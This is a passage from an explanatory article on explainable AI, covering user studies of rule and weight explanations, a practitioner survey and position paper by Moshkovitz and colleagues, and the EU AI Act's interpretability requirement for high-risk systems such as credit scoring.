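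| Predict the output for wine, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Reverse the prediction for wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Rules worked better for mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear and the tree was slightly smaller. But participants found rules hard to remember. Hiding the tree lowered their accuracy from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine, while hiding the weights made no significant difference.

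The researchers chose test cases on which the explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time, so anyone who followed a visible tree perfectly would have scored about 90%. Participants scored well below this even though they had passed a comprehension test. The researchers excluded another 300 people, many of whom might have done worse.

The results for reversing predictions are especially relevant to the logical definitions, because a complete list of sufficient sets determines which changes would alter a prediction, but people may be unable to work out those changes. The low success rate is partly due to differences between the tree and the network, since a change that reverses the tree's prediction may not reverse the network's. People who had learned rules also made smaller changes, perhaps because they were trying to just cross a threshold.

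No kind of explanation has consistently helped people most. Bin Rawshan and colleagues cite one earlier study in which rules from Anchors helped people predict a model's behaviour more precisely and with less effort, and a broader one in which LIME's weights helped more than rules. For predicting the effects of changes, one study found no clear advantage for either, and another found that weights helped more. A designer therefore can't infer from a proof of sufficiency or an exact Shapley value which format a particular group of users will find easiest.

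### What practitioners need

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue in a 2026 position paper that better foundations should come before more methods. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, and they named 16 different techniques. Eighteen of the 34 chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and only 10 because it had rigorous research behind it.

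Fifteen respondents did not know how to assess an explanation's quality, and 15 had trouble explaining results to end users. Eight either did not check faithfulness or assumed it, and four ran user studies. Even so, 26 said the methods had helped them at least moderately. The sample is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, so these figures are better evidence of which problems occur than of how common they are.

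Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a map that correctly highlights a lesion in a breast scan. If the radiologist has already seen the lesion, the map may be faithful and still be no help with the diagnosis or the next step. They recommend that a paper on explanations meet five conditions:

- It defines precisely what it wants to explain, for whom and for what purpose.
- It makes claims that an experiment could refute.
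- It tests whether the explanations are faithful to the model.
- It describes a concrete use in the real world.
- It evaluates the explanations in that setting with the intended users.

They want researchers to test automatic scores such as sparsity or stability rather than reject them. Researchers should treat the usefulness of each score as a hypothesis and check whether the score predicts how well people do a particular task.

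One objection is that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could tell they were making progress because their models' predictions improved, while explanation researchers have no comparable signal. User studies like the two above could provide one for particular tasks, though their results may not carry over to other users.

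### A legal requirement based on use

Only three of the 34 respondents gave compliance with regulations as a goal, but this goal may become more common in Europe. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Models that assess people's creditworthiness normally count as high-risk.

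*The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including credit assessment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The Act's requirement depends on what the deployer can do with the output, not on a formal property such as sufficiency. A provider could give a lender a provably minimal sufficient set of features for every loan refusal. If loan officers could not tell from these sets when to question a decision, the proofs alone would probably not meet the requirement.
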